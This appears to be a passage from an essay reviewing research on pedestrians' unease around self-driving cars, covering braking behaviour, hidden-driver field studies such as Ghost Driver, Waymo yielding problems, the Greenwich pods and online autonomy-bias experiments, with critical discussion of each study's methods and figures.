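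Early braking can be hard to see. In its first second of braking, the gentle car slows by only about 5 km/h, while the late one slows by 15 km/h and its nose dips. A driver who wanted pedestrians to understand would presumably brake early but a little harder than necessary at first, then ease off.

Even a car that stops well can unsettle a pedestrian if it then creeps forward. At 5 km/h, it would cover the last five metres to her path in 3.6 seconds. She needs 4.7 seconds to cross the street, so if they set off together, the car would reach her path while she was still in its lane.

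People seem to prefer early braking. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019) cites two experiments in which participants judged a car that slowed early to be more controlled and reliable than one that slowed late.

### Crossing without a signal

In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore, Currano and colleagues hid a car's driver so that it looked driverless, then drove it through everyday traffic with no external display. Every pedestrian crossed in front of it without an explicit signal. The car surprised some of them, and others didn't notice that it was supposed to be driving itself. Moore and colleagues suggest that a car's motion may be all that pedestrians need in routine encounters. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a similar study by Fuest and colleagues, in which pedestrians could generally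 tell from the driving whether the car would stop.

A human was driving, as in any Wizard of Oz study, so neither result shows that pedestrians can read the movements of a software-driven car as easily. Crossing in front of a car also doesn't mean feeling at ease with it, since the surprised pedestrians crossed too. Some people noticed nothing, which suggests that an empty seat is easy to miss when the car moves normally.

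### Eleven seconds at the kerb

A self-driving car's movements aren't always so easy to read. "The Halting Problem", by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, closely analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) retells one of its examples. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows down as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family finally starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. Somebody in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

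The car could plausibly have stopped to give way, or because its software had failed to choose an action. The family had already offered to let it go first, so they had some reason to doubt that the software had interpreted the situation correctly, but after 11 seconds they evidently decided that the car was giving way.

The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, an article about the same research, describes a tendency for these cars to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they perceive a problem. That would mean the trouble isn't limited to a few clumsy encounters. Pedestrians can normally take a stop near a crossing as a sign that somebody has noticed them, but this sign becomes less reliable the more often cars stop for problems pedestrians can't see.

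The footage can't show how common such encounters were, because enthusiasts filmed it and chose what to upload. It also dates from 2023 or earlier, and the cars have changed a good deal since. In *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), Brown and Eric Laurier had already used public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to study how drivers communicate through movement. Brown evidently still considers this an unsolved problem for engineers. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says that people show their intentions by driving sometimes slowly and sometimes quickly, and that computers struggle with this kind of interaction.

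### What Nissan's engineers left out

Vinkhuyzen had earlier worked on a team of social scientists at Nissan, where the research director wanted cars that would neither drive too aggressively nor yield constantly. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin describe how the team filmed city junctions and interviewed people there. They found that pedestrians at American four-way stops have priority in the crosswalk, but that it isn't clear whether this applies while they are still waiting at the kerb. People often settle this by negotiating. In one clip, a woman holds her partner back and waves a driver on, the driver waves them on in return, and they cross.

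In another clip, two women step into the street as if to cross, then stop, look around and point. A waiting driver sees that they are working out where to go, and drives on. To do the same, a driverless car would have to recognise that the women were together and discussing their route. If it only tracked their positions, it might wait for them indefinitely, and they would not know why.

The team found that drivers at four-way stops often "piggyback", meaning that a driver who should wait crosses alongside a car that is already blocking the others. This breaks the official order but bothers nobody. The engineers readily adopted this finding, and the behavior was easy to program because the software already kept track of whose turn it was.

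In a footnote, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin add that engineers programming a car's movement don't start by considering what that movement communicates to other people. This may be the best explanation of why a car's movement could be safe but hard to read. A car can slow down, pause and edge forward for good technical reasons without anyone having considered how this looks from the kerb. But the footnote describes one company in 2016, and other companies may well have worked differently.

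### Does aggressive driving reduce trust?

To study the effect of driving style, Jayaraman and colleagues put 30 people, 28 of them students, in virtual reality headsets on a treadmill that let them walk in any direction. Participants carried three balls, one at a time, across a one-way street with two lanes. The task gave them a reason to cross repeatedly and partly disguised what the researchers were interested in. The cars had nobody inside and approached at 35 mph. Each participant encountered three driving styles, with and without a traffic light:

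- Defensive cars reacted from 50 metres away, slowed to 4 metres per second for someone waiting at the kerb, and stopped 3 metres from anyone in the road.
- Normal cars reacted from 30 metres, slowed to 7 metres per second for someone waiting, and stopped 2 metres from anyone in their lane.
- Aggressive cars reacted from 10 metres, didn't slow for someone waiting, and stopped 1 metre from anyone in their lane.

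(The aggressive settings don't describe a possible emergency stop. Even at the maximum deceleration the researchers allowed, 8 m/s², a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 35 mph.)

Participants noticed the differences, rating the three styles at 2.67, 3.44 and 4.24 out of 7 for aggressiveness. They trusted a car less if they found it more aggressive. They also trusted cars more when there was a traffic light, and aggressiveness then had less effect on their trust. This fits the idea that people need to read a car's movement mainly when they have no other way to know who will go first.

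The evidence that driving style itself changed participants' trust is weaker than it looks. Jayaraman and colleagues based their analysis on how aggressive each participant thought the car was, which correlated fairly strongly with trust (-0.47). The driving style they had programmed hardly correlated with trust at all (-0.08). Participants who distrusted a car for some other reason may have been more inclined to call it aggressive.

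Participants who trusted the cars more crossed closer to them but also waited longer before crossing. The researchers hadn't expected the longer wait and suggest that these people felt less hurried. If that is right, a long wait at the kerb is an unreliable sign of unease.

### Cars that always or never give way

A car may also need to respond to what other people do. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* describes an experiment in which 50 New York drivers met an automated car at junctions without traffic lights in a virtual reality simulator. One version of the car kept deciding whether to go or wait, using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Another never gave way. The third was supposed to always give way, but it rolled slowly and steadily up to the junction and then drove through without stopping.

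Drivers found the responsive car the least stressful. On a five-point scale, their stress was 0.49 points lower than with the slow-rolling car and 0.78 points lower than with the car that never gave way. They were most hesitant with the slow-rolling car, by about 0.4 points, and about equally hesitant with the other two. One participant couldn't tell whether the slow-rolling car would wait or keep going. Another said it was like meeting Waymos in San Francisco, where they had "stared at each other for up to 30 seconds".

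This counts against the view that people only need to be able to predict what the car will do. Drivers could predict the car that never gave way, and one said that its firmness saved mental effort, but they still found it the most stressful of the three. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the stress either. When participants reacted strongly against the car, the researchers asked whether they recognised its behaviour, and all but two said they did, from New York traffic.

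The participants were driving, so applying the results to pedestrians needs some care. A pedestrian has no car body to protect her and can't claim the junction on equal terms, so a car that never gives way would probably frighten her more than it would a driver. But she can stop within a step, so a moment's hesitation matters less. The finding about slow rolling seems the most likely to apply to pedestrians, because a car that keeps approaching slowly is just as ambiguous to someone on foot. The sizes of the differences could easily change with pedestrians.

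### A dozen Waymos in a week

*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in late 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week failing to yield to him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. The road had a 35 mph speed limit, and the cars failed to yield even when he was stuck on the median halfway across, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*.

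Waymo replied that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* explains that the software looks for signs such as forward motion, and that a car may also keep going if the cars next to it aren't yielding. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, whatever a company predicts.

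In his video, Fowler takes one step off the kerb and then stops to see what the car will do. Careful pedestrians do this, but software that looks for forward motion may classify him as not crossing. The car may then not have slowed down unless he kept walking, which he wouldn't do until it slowed. Human drivers also guess whether a pedestrian will cross, and a count of Waymos that failed to stop doesn't show whether human drivers on that road did any better.

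Fowler's experience is also surprising given the cars' reputation for caution at the time, though that reputation was fading by the end of 2025. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes Chris Ludwick of Waymo as saying that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

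Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian Bindley interviewed, noticed the change in a crosswalk, when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. It startled him, and he guessed that the company had made the software more aggressive. Many human drivers pull away like this, so he was probably startled because he had learned to expect gentler driving from a Waymo. A software update can change how a whole fleet drives at once, which doesn't happen with a city's human drivers, so pedestrians who have learned to read robotaxis may have to learn again.

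The newer style hasn't ended the trouble with pedestrians. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (June 2026) reported that a CNN investigation had found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but acknowledged that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving. This doesn't show that assertive driving caused the close calls. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, so a fleet can have a good safety record and still startle people.

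### When awkward driving is also rude

Some of this driving is both hard to read and inconsiderate. The family at the kerb couldn't tell what the car was doing, and it also seemed to let them go first and then didn't, which would be bad manners in a human driver. One participant in the driving experiment criticised the same slow roll on both grounds, calling the car "pushy aggressive" and explaining that such drivers are uncomfortable to encounter because their intention is ambiguous.

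The norm-violation view and the motion view therefore share much of their evidence. Both predict that people would feel better if a manufacturer stopped its cars from creeping at pedestrians. They differ when a car's movement is clear but inconsiderate. Fowler could see that the Waymos were going past him, and he objected because he thought they should have stopped. Another participant in the driving experiment reached a junction first, but the car that never gave way went ahead anyway. The driver wondered, "why are you doing this?", much like the people who demanded an explanation from Garfinkel's students at home.

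These cases favour the norm-violation view only slightly. A car that fails to give way is also dangerous, so some of the stress may have been fear.

### When nothing goes wrong

The motion view has most difficulty explaining unease in smooth encounters. If a driverless car brakes in good time, stops five metres short and stays there until the pedestrian has crossed, she has no movement to misread, so any unease she still feels must have another cause. In the Gothenburg parking garage, a human drove the car in every encounter, yet people felt less safe as it approached when it seemed to be driving itself and showed no lights. Comparisons that hold the motion constant test this view better than videos of cars driving badly.

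A defender of the view could reply that a pedestrian only knows an encounter was smooth once it is over. While the car is slowing down, she has to predict what it will do next. If she has come across cars that set off again in front of people, as the one in the Ghost Driver study did, she may reasonably worry that this one will too. That could well be true, but her unease would then come from what she believes about driverless cars, because the same stop by a human driver wouldn't have worried her.

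## What pedestrians do when a driverless car arrives

If driverless cars unsettle pedestrians, some of that unease should show in their behaviour. They might hang back, take a detour, hurry across or stare. Watching them also avoids a weakness of questionnaires, which can suggest the idea of unease to the people answering. Several teams have watched pedestrians meet a vehicle with no visible driver, and most of the pedestrians behaved quite calmly.

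### A man dressed as a car seat

The best-known of these studies, *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), borrowed its method from a YouTube prank. In the winter of 2015, the researchers made a hollow car seat out of wire mesh and papier-mâché, covered it with an ordinary seat cover and put a driver inside. He looked out through black see-through fabric and wore black gloves to hold the bottom of the steering wheel. The researchers wanted people to notice the car, an electric Volkswagen Golf, so they added sensors as props and put stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" on the bonnet and doors.

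The study took place at two sites on the Stanford campus, a car park exit where cars cross a pavement and pedestrians have priority, and a roundabout full of cyclists. A coordinator told the driver by radio when to set off, so that the car reached the pavement just as somebody was about to cross. The driver was cautious on the first day. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later and briefly started again after stopping, to imitate a car that detected pedestrians unreliably.

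Cameras recorded 67 people meeting the car, and only two clearly avoided it by walking round it. Both did so on the second day, when the car was driving jerkily, and both looked for a driver to clear up the confusion. Eighteen of the 67 were at the roundabout, where the researchers were mainly watching cyclists, so two out of 49 is a fairer count. Some others slowed down or stopped briefly when the car started again, but most people still crossed.

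This fits the view that movement is what matters, because the seat looked just as empty on the first day, when nobody walked round the car. The comparison is rough, though. Rothenbücher and colleagues don't say how many people encountered the jerky driving, and they ran no trials with a visible driver, so we can't tell how many people would walk round an ordinary car that lurched at them.

Of the 30 people who stopped for an interview, 24 (80%) had noticed that there was no driver and 26 (87%) believed that the car was driving itself. At least two people therefore believed this without being sure that the seat was empty, presumably because of the stickers and sensors. Nearly everyone who described the driving used favourable words, such as "smooth" or "deliberate", and 19 of the 22 who answered a question about the driving said that the car had done what they expected.

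Yet some interviewees said that they "didn't feel very comfortable" or that they "kept an eye out while crossing". One decided afterwards that crossing had been riskier than it seemed because nobody was at the wheel, but added that there were also no human errors to worry about. The researchers don't give a count of such remarks, but the remarks show that people can feel uneasy and still cross in a way that looks normal on video.

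It is hard to know how much the empty seat caused these feelings. AlAdawy and colleagues point out that the interviews took place after the crossing, so nobody knows when people noticed there was no driver or whether it affected what they did. For example, a pedestrian who first looked into the car when she was halfway across had decided to cross before she saw the empty seat.

The 80% may also be too high for ordinary traffic. The interviewers began with open questions, but the sixth was "Could you tell that there was no driver in the car?", which makes it easy to say yes. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, where the hidden driver used an ordinary grey Toyota, most cyclists never mentioned the missing driver unprompted. Cyclists have less time to look than pedestrians, but the same paper reports that Moore and colleagues, who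 tested pedestrians' reactions to a driver in a similar costume, thought few would have noticed without the props.

### A breach that people enjoyed

Rothenbücher and colleagues designed their study as a breaching experiment that broke the expectation that every moving car has a driver. When Garfinkel's students behaved like lodgers at home, they met bewilderment and anger, but people at Stanford were mostly curious and excited. Some photographed the car or posted about it on social media. The researchers describe the overall effect as positive, in contrast to the bad feeling caused by breaches of social relationships.

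This is evidence against a simple version of the norm-violation view, on which a car with nobody in charge makes people uneasy just by arriving. Only one person seemed upset, after the car crept forward on the second day. "If it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction", this pedestrian said, but an autonomous car was interesting, so the incident mattered less. People may be poor at guessing how they would have reacted to a human driver, but this is the forgiveness we would expect if norms of courtesy don't fully apply to machines.

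The study is weaker evidence against more careful versions of the view. People often enjoy a breach when it is a novelty. Pedestrians will gather round a street performer who blocks the pavement, but they might resent him if he stood there every morning on their way to work. The stickers may also have partly met the expectation that somebody should be in charge, because anyone who read "Stanford" on the bonnet while walking through Stanford could assume that a responsible institution was operating the car and probably watching it.

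When the car started again unexpectedly, people repeatedly searched it for a driver. Garfinkel would have seen this as an attempt at repair. The search suggests that the driver's absence matters mainly once something has gone wrong and somebody needs to sort it out. But a driver could also have shown whether the car was about to move, so the search fits the information view equally well.

### Taking the costume abroad

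*¡Vamos!* (Currano, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in Mexico using a car with a hidden driver. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, the researchers went abroad because people in the San Francisco Bay Area had got used to seeing autonomous vehicles. In Mexico City, some pedestrians nudged their friends towards the car or walked directly in front of it. In Colima, which the article describes as more rural, people were more sceptical and more likely to let the car clear the junction first.

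The playfulness in Mexico City suggests some fear, because pushing a friend towards something is only funny if that thing is at least slightly alarming. People would be unlikely to do this in front of a driver who was looking at them, so they probably didn't feel that anyone in the car would mind. This is weak evidence against the idea that they sensed a social presence.

The waiting in Colima looks more like unease, but people there may also wait for ordinary cars. The Drive gives no figures for either place.

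A Dutch version of the study did include an ordinary car. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, studied 130 people and found that pedestrians behaved differently when the driver was hidden. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than lone pedestrians did, but looked at the ordinary car for less time.

The long looks from groups seem more like shared curiosity than fear. Frightened people might be expected to stare longest when alone, since they would have nobody else to keep watch. This is only a guess, because friends might also stare while they discuss whether it is safe to cross.

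At least one Dutch group reacted more strongly. "We were trying to run away from it. It's creepy", a pedestrian said in a comment that The Drive quotes. Here the unease does show up in behaviour, and "creepy" is the word that the uncanny explanation would predict. But the pedestrian partly blamed not knowing how the vehicles work, which sounds closer to McAndrew and Koehnke's doubt about whether something is a threat than to horror at a wheel turning by itself.

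### Outside a supermarket in Thalwil

A field trial in Switzerland used a car that could move with nobody in it, so no driver had to hide in a costume. Swisstech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* describes the trial, in which the research institute Empa, the consulting firm EBP and the Swiss Pedestrian Association had a red Hyundai park itself in front of a large supermarket in the town of Thalwil. They filmed passers-by for two days in June 2022 and interviewed people afterwards.

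Miriam Elser of Empa said that many people reacted to the car and tried to make eye contact with a person in control of it. Older pedestrians in particular did this, and were also more afraid of the technology. Younger people trusted it more or were barely impressed.

The Stanford pedestrians searched for a driver when the car behaved oddly, but people in Thalwil looked for somebody even though the car was only parking. This is some of the best street evidence for the idea that people expect a responsible person to be in charge of a moving car. However, remote parking systems usually have an operator nearby with the key, so anyone who knew this had a practical reason to look around. Catching the operator's eye would give them information as well as reassurance that somebody is responsible.

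Researchers should be cautious about campus studies because of the age difference. If it is mostly older people who feel uneasy, a team that films students walking between lectures will see little unease. But Swisstech gives no numbers, and older people may be more wary of any car manoeuvring outside a supermarket because they can't get out of the way as easily.

### The pods on the Greenwich Peninsula

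The most detailed observations come from London, where four small electric pods ran as a shuttle along the Thames in early 2018. In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, Hulse (2023) wanted to test a prediction that pedestrians would take more risks around autonomous vehicles because they would expect the vehicles to be cautious and obey the law.

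Before the trial, Hulse surveyed 267 people who lived or worked in the borough of Greenwich. They thought pedestrians ran about the same risk of injury near autonomous vehicles as near ordinary ones. Observers then discreetly watched 330 people encounter the pods in a space previously used only by pedestrians and cyclists. The pods travelled at about 9 mph and were labelled "driverless" on the outside. Each carried a steward who could take over, but the windows were reflective and the seats faced inwards, so people outside couldn't see the occupants' faces.

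Of the 66 people who crossed the pods' path, 89% didn't wait for the pod to pass, compared with 60% to 65% in the studies of ordinary traffic that Hulse cites. Only 15% hesitated after stepping out, a smaller share than in ordinary traffic. But nearly half of those who didn't wait changed course and went behind the pod, and some of those who crossed in front of it sped up. Hulse concludes that people set off confidently and became less confident as the pod got closer.

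The other 264 people were moving along the same lane as a pod. When a pod approached head-on, 95% gave way, compared with 73% when it came from behind. They mostly moved to the open river side rather than the side with a tall hoarding. With no pods around, 54% of people had walked in the middle or spread out across the space, and 33% had kept to the river side.

Hulse interprets this as a sign of uncertainty and discomfort. In most shared spaces that researchers have studied, drivers of ordinary vehicles tend to give way to pedestrians, but here the pedestrians gave way. Hulse draws on uncertainty reduction theory, which holds that people who don't know what to expect from a stranger fall back on familiar rules, in this case getting out of the way of a motor vehicle. On this interpretation, people moved to the river side to keep their distance, and the 30% who slowed down were giving themselves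 time to see what the pod would do.

### Would they have moved over for a milk float?

Hulse's explanation is plausible, but the observations also fit several more ordinary ones. The baseline came from a space with no motor vehicles. When a pod 1.7 metres wide enters a lane where people have been walking three abreast, somebody has to move, and most people would prefer not to be caught between it and a hoarding. They might have moved in the same way for a slow vehicle with a human driver. Hulse had no human-driven vehicle in the same space to rule this out.

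Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018) wrote an earlier report on the same observations, *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles*, for the transport research company TRL. It gives more weight to the possibility that people were cautious mainly because motor vehicles were sharing the space, or because these ones were electric, and less because they were driverless. The pods were quiet, and people who failed to move when one came up behind them may not have heard it. Some of those who slowed down may have been startled by it.

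The earlier report also makes the yielding figures look less dramatic. According to that report, the people Hulse later counted as giving way had "kept/moved" to one side, so the 95% includes anyone who was already walking at the side and stayed there. When there were no pods, 46% of people walked at one side or the other.

The comparison with other shared spaces is uncertain too. Both publications cite a study of ordinary traffic in a shared space in Ashford, Kent. Hulse's later paper reports that pedestrians there gave way and waited 52% of the time, while the TRL report says that 72% initially yielded. If the 72% figure is the better comparison, people in Greenwich gave way to a pod behind them about as often as people in Ashford gave way to ordinary traffic. Hulse also describes a small German study in which people left about as much room for an autonomous vehicle as they would for an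 ordinary one, although they sometimes stepped onto the grass.

The crossing results can also be explained without assuming much unease. People who walk round the back of a slow vehicle are taking the quickest safe route. Speeding up in front of an approaching vehicle is normal too, and only 9% of people did so across all the crossings, compared with 21% to 32% in the studies of ordinary traffic.

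Politeness is another possibility, as it was when pedestrians stood aside for the shuttle in Sion. Curiosity could explain some of the slowing down. Hulse and colleagues noticed that several people took photographs and that the longer stares usually came after the pod had passed. Frightened people would presumably stare at it as it approached.

The observers saw only two people try to communicate with the pods, both during passing encounters and neither during crossings. A young man refused to move and made the pod crawl behind him, then shouted and gestured at it before letting it by. Another man pressed his face against the door until the pod stopped, and seemed delighted. The young man may have been treating the pod as a rival, or he may have been annoyed with whoever was inside.

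The Greenwich study doesn't include any account from the people in the lane of how they felt. Only seven pedestrians filled in the TRL report's survey about meeting a pod. All of them were favourable to driverless vehicles on public roads, some with conditions, and they typically rated the risk from the pods as moderately low. Seven volunteers are too few to represent 330 passers-by, but their answers don't support the idea that discomfort was widespread. Other respondents worried that the pods would take over a space meant for walking and cycling, a complaint unrelated to eeriness or missing signals. One said that a pod had taken up the whole cycle lane and had come with three "guides", so some passers-by could see people accompanying the pod.

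Hulse is probably right that people were cautious. It is much less clear that they were cautious because nobody was driving.

### Calm on video

Field studies have an advantage over most other research on this subject because the pedestrians have somewhere to go and a real vehicle in front of them. The researchers who used the seat costume found that people who knew about the test behaved differently because they expected to see something special. Hiding both the driver and the experiment avoids this. Pedestrians have also reacted calmly outside campuses. *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019) describes a hidden-driver study in real traffic, in which most pedestrians paid little attention to the car's autonomous appearance.

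Calm behaviour is weak evidence that pedestrians feel calm. Somebody who is late for a lecture will cross in front of a car that unsettles her, especially if it has already stopped, and observers will record an ordinary crossing. Field studies can show that unease is seldom strong enough to make people change their route, but they can't show that unease is rare.

The interviews may not fully fill this gap, because the people who agree to them are not a random sample. The researchers at Stanford couldn't safely stop cyclists, so their 30 interviewees presumably came from the 49 people at the car park exit, which leaves 19 who walked on. Some were in a hurry, and others may have disliked the car and wanted to get away. Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledge that people with a good experience or an interest in the car may have been more willing to talk, and that a campus in Silicon Valley attracts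 people who are curious about technology.

Novelty makes the results even harder to interpret. It can make people wary of a car they would soon get used to, or so interested in it that they don't notice they are uneasy. A pedestrian who films the first driverless car she sees might be used to them by the hundredth, or might have noticed by then that they make her uneasy.

Hidden-driver studies are also limited because they don't show people how software drives. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) makes this criticism of research on how human drivers respond to automated vehicles, and it applies to research on pedestrians too. When Rothenbücher and colleagues trained their driver, they knew of no standard for how autonomous cars drove and relied only on anecdotes, such as that the cars were slow. They could make their car jerk forward,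 but they had to guess whether real autonomous cars would. The pods in Greenwich and the Hyundai in Thalwil drove themselves, but far more slowly than a robotaxi on a city street.

A better field study would have the same driver take the same car past the same crossing all week, wearing the costume on half the runs and plainly visible on the others. Observers who didn't know whether the driver was in costume could measure from the film how long people waited, how fast they walked and how much room they left. The Delft researchers did alternate the costume in this way, but with recruited cyclists on a closed path. Even this design would change two things at once, because people on the costume runs would see no driver and most would also believe that the car was driving itself.

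## Whether believing that a car drives itself is enough to cause unease

Researchers can study the belief on its own by showing people the same car and changing only how they describe it. If pedestrians' unease depends entirely on how a car moves, calling the car self-driving should make no difference. According to the other views, it could.

Autonomy bias is the difference in how comfortable or safe the same encounter seems when people believe the car drives itself. The bias is negative if the belief makes the encounter seem worse.

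### The same eight clips

*Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test, which used deception. The researchers chose eight clips from 2018 video of 11 Vancouver crosswalks without traffic lights. In each clip, a pedestrian met a dark, fairly new saloon car that could pass for a self-driving one, though a human was presumably driving. In late 2021, 1,133 people in British Columbia watched the clips online. The survey labelled four of the cars, chosen at random for each person, as self-driving and the other four as regular. The advertisement for the survey didn't mention self-driving cars, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about them.

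After each clip, participants rated whether the car had yielded as it should, whether the risk of injury was low and whether the pedestrian had felt comfortable. They were judging a stranger's comfort from a screen, not reporting unease they had felt themselves at the kerb.

When the researchers finally admitted the deception, 102 people said that they hadn't believed it. But 60 of them had already reported differences in how the two kinds of car behaved. Gill and colleagues concluded that these people had been fooled and didn't like to admit it, so they kept their answers, dropped the other 42 people and analysed the remaining 1,091. The reported differences are interesting in themselves, because they suggest that a label can change how people see a car's movement. (By bad luck, though, some people's four "self-driving" clips may really have shown worse driving.)

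### A small average

Each participant saw each clip only once, so the researchers couldn't compare one person's ratings of the same clip under both labels. They used a regression model instead, which splits every rating into four parts:

rating = (b × passing time) + clip effect + person effect + label effect

Passing time measures how narrowly the pedestrian and the car missed each other, and b is the number of points each extra second adds. The clip effect covers everything else about the encounter, such as the car's speed. The person effect accounts for people who give high or low ratings in general. The label effect varies from person to person and applies only to clips labeled self-driving, so it measures each person's autonomy bias. For example, someone who rated comfort one point higher than expected for the regular cars and one point lower for the self-driving ones would have a bias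 of −2.

The average biases were small but statistically significant, at −0.45 for comfort, −0.35 for yielding and −0.20 for safety on a scale from −10 to 10. The label lowered comfort ratings more than safety ratings, so it may do more than make people expect an accident, although the difference is also small.

The label changed the ratings even though the cars moved in the same way, which counts against the strict version of the motion view. But movement still had a larger effect, as one extra second of passing time raised the comfort rating by 1.12 points, about two and a half times as much as the label lowered it.

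### From seconds to metres

A self-driving car would have to give the average person 0.4 seconds more passing time (0.45 / 1.12) to seem as comfortable as a regular car. Gill and colleagues calculate that 3.7 extra seconds would be enough for 85% of people.

Passing time here means the time between the first road user leaving the point where the two paths cross and the second reaching it. If the pedestrian goes first and the car keeps its speed, the extra seconds can be converted into distance. A car doing 30 km/h covers 8.3 metres per second, so 0.4 seconds is about 3.3 metres and 3.7 seconds is about 31 metres. Suppose a regular car is two seconds, or 17 metres, away when the pedestrian clears its path. A self-driving car would have to be about 20 metres away to make an average person equally comfortable, and about 48 metres away to do the same for 85% of people.

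The conversion doesn't work if the car slows down, because the car then takes longer to arrive without being as far away as the conversion implies. If the car goes first, the extra time is a delay before the pedestrian reaches the car's path. At a walking speed of 1.49 metres per second, a pedestrian covers only about 60 centimetres in 0.4 seconds.

The 0.4 seconds is modest. In an earlier study at the same crosswalks, the team found that human-driven cars had to give pedestrians 1.2 seconds more than bicycles did to seem equally comfortable. Switching from a bicycle to a car therefore mattered about three times as much as switching from a human driver to software.

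The 3.7 seconds is much less reliable. All the clips had passing times under four seconds, so adding 3.7 seconds to most of them gives a time longer than any that participants saw. The estimate of how much comfort changes with each second also comes from only eight clips, and because the model includes a separate effect for each clip, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between clips is due to passing time.

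Random error is a bigger problem. The comfort biases had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 3.84 points, but the typical standard error of one person's estimate was 3.16 points. An error this large is unsurprising, since each estimate compares four ratings with four others. If the errors are independent, the real standard deviation is roughly √(3.84² − 3.16²), or 2.2 points. Assuming that the biases follow a bell curve, about 2.4 extra seconds, or 20 metres at 30 km/h, would then be enough for 85% of people. This correction is rough, but it suggests that 3.7 seconds is too high.

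The same problem affects the main split of the population. Gill and colleagues classify 41% of people as biased against self-driving cars by at least one second, 34% as biased in their favour and 25% as roughly neutral. Random error moves people out of the middle group, so the true share of neutral people is probably higher than 25%. Still, 13.5% of participants had an individually significant comfort bias, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so people do seem to differ.

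Gill and colleagues recommend programming self-driving cars to give pedestrians the extra time. They cite a study of road tests in two American cities and Singapore in which self-driving cars gave pedestrians 0.02 to 0.13 seconds less than human drivers did. Extra time would probably help, but it only compensates for the effect of the label, and someone who finds the car eerie may still find it eerie when it is 20 metres further away.

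### Why smaller studies found nothing

Two earlier experiments found no effect on people's decisions to cross. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018) had 24 people stand beside a closed road in the Netherlands while a passenger steered the approaching car with a joystick. In some runs, the dummy driver read a newspaper or sat inattentively in a car with "self-driving" signs. Instead of crossing, participants indicated the moment when they would no longer have set off, according to *How autonomous cars influence pedestrians’ behaviour*, an article in Delft's university newspaper, Delta. Neither this moment nor their stress ratings differed significantly between the cars.

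Most participants nevertheless said that the car's appearance had influenced them. Only about half thought that it had ever driven itself, so the experiment could hardly test the effect of that belief on the others. Van der Kint told Delta that the set-up wasn't ideal and that the team wanted to repeat the study in a simulator.

In *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation*, Dey, Martens and colleagues (2019) showed sixty people videos of a BMW and a Renault Twizy, a tiny, futuristic-looking electric car, and asked whether they would cross at distances from 45 metres down to 1.5. They told participants whether a person or the car itself was supposed to be driving, but this made no significant difference at any distance. Whether the car was slowing down mattered most. When its movement left this unclear, people were less confident in front of the Twizy than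 in front of the BMW at some distances.

These results don't conflict with the Canadian ones. Each of Dey and colleagues' participants heard only one label, so differences between people would have hidden an average effect as small as the one in British Columbia. Also, the experiment measured willingness to cross, which may stay the same even when people feel less comfortable.

No team seems to have repeated the Canadian deception in 2025 or 2026. In one related newer test, *Virtual Reality Study on Pedestrians’ Perceived Trust in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Ilic, Lindner and colleagues, 2025), people trusted a car almost equally with a driver (4.7) and without one (4.6). In interviews, however, they interpreted the driverless car's behaviour differently. This fits the Canadian participants' reports of differences in driving, so the driverless label and the car's movement may not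 be fully separate causes of unease. For example, a pedestrian who sees a car pause may think the driver is being polite, but may interpret the same pause in a driverless car as a sign that the software is confused.

### An empty seat or a driver on the phone

Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, varied what people saw in the car. Twenty people at the University of Leeds put on virtual reality headsets and decided 108 times whether to cross a one-lane street in front of a car approaching at 30 km/h. The driver looked ahead, looked at his phone or wasn't there. The car stopped in half of the trials.

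The driver had no effect on how often people crossed. They crossed 85% of the time with the attentive driver, 86% with the driver on his phone and 85% with the empty seat. Afterwards, however, they rated their safety at 5.69 out of 7 with the attentive driver, 3.98 with the empty seat and 3.02 with the driver on his phone.

The empty seat made no apparent difference to the number of crossings, but it lowered the safety rating by 1.7 points. That drop looks much larger than the Canadian effect, but participants rated each kind of driver once, after seeing all three many times, which made the contrast hard to miss. The researchers had also removed the car's windows so that people could see inside.

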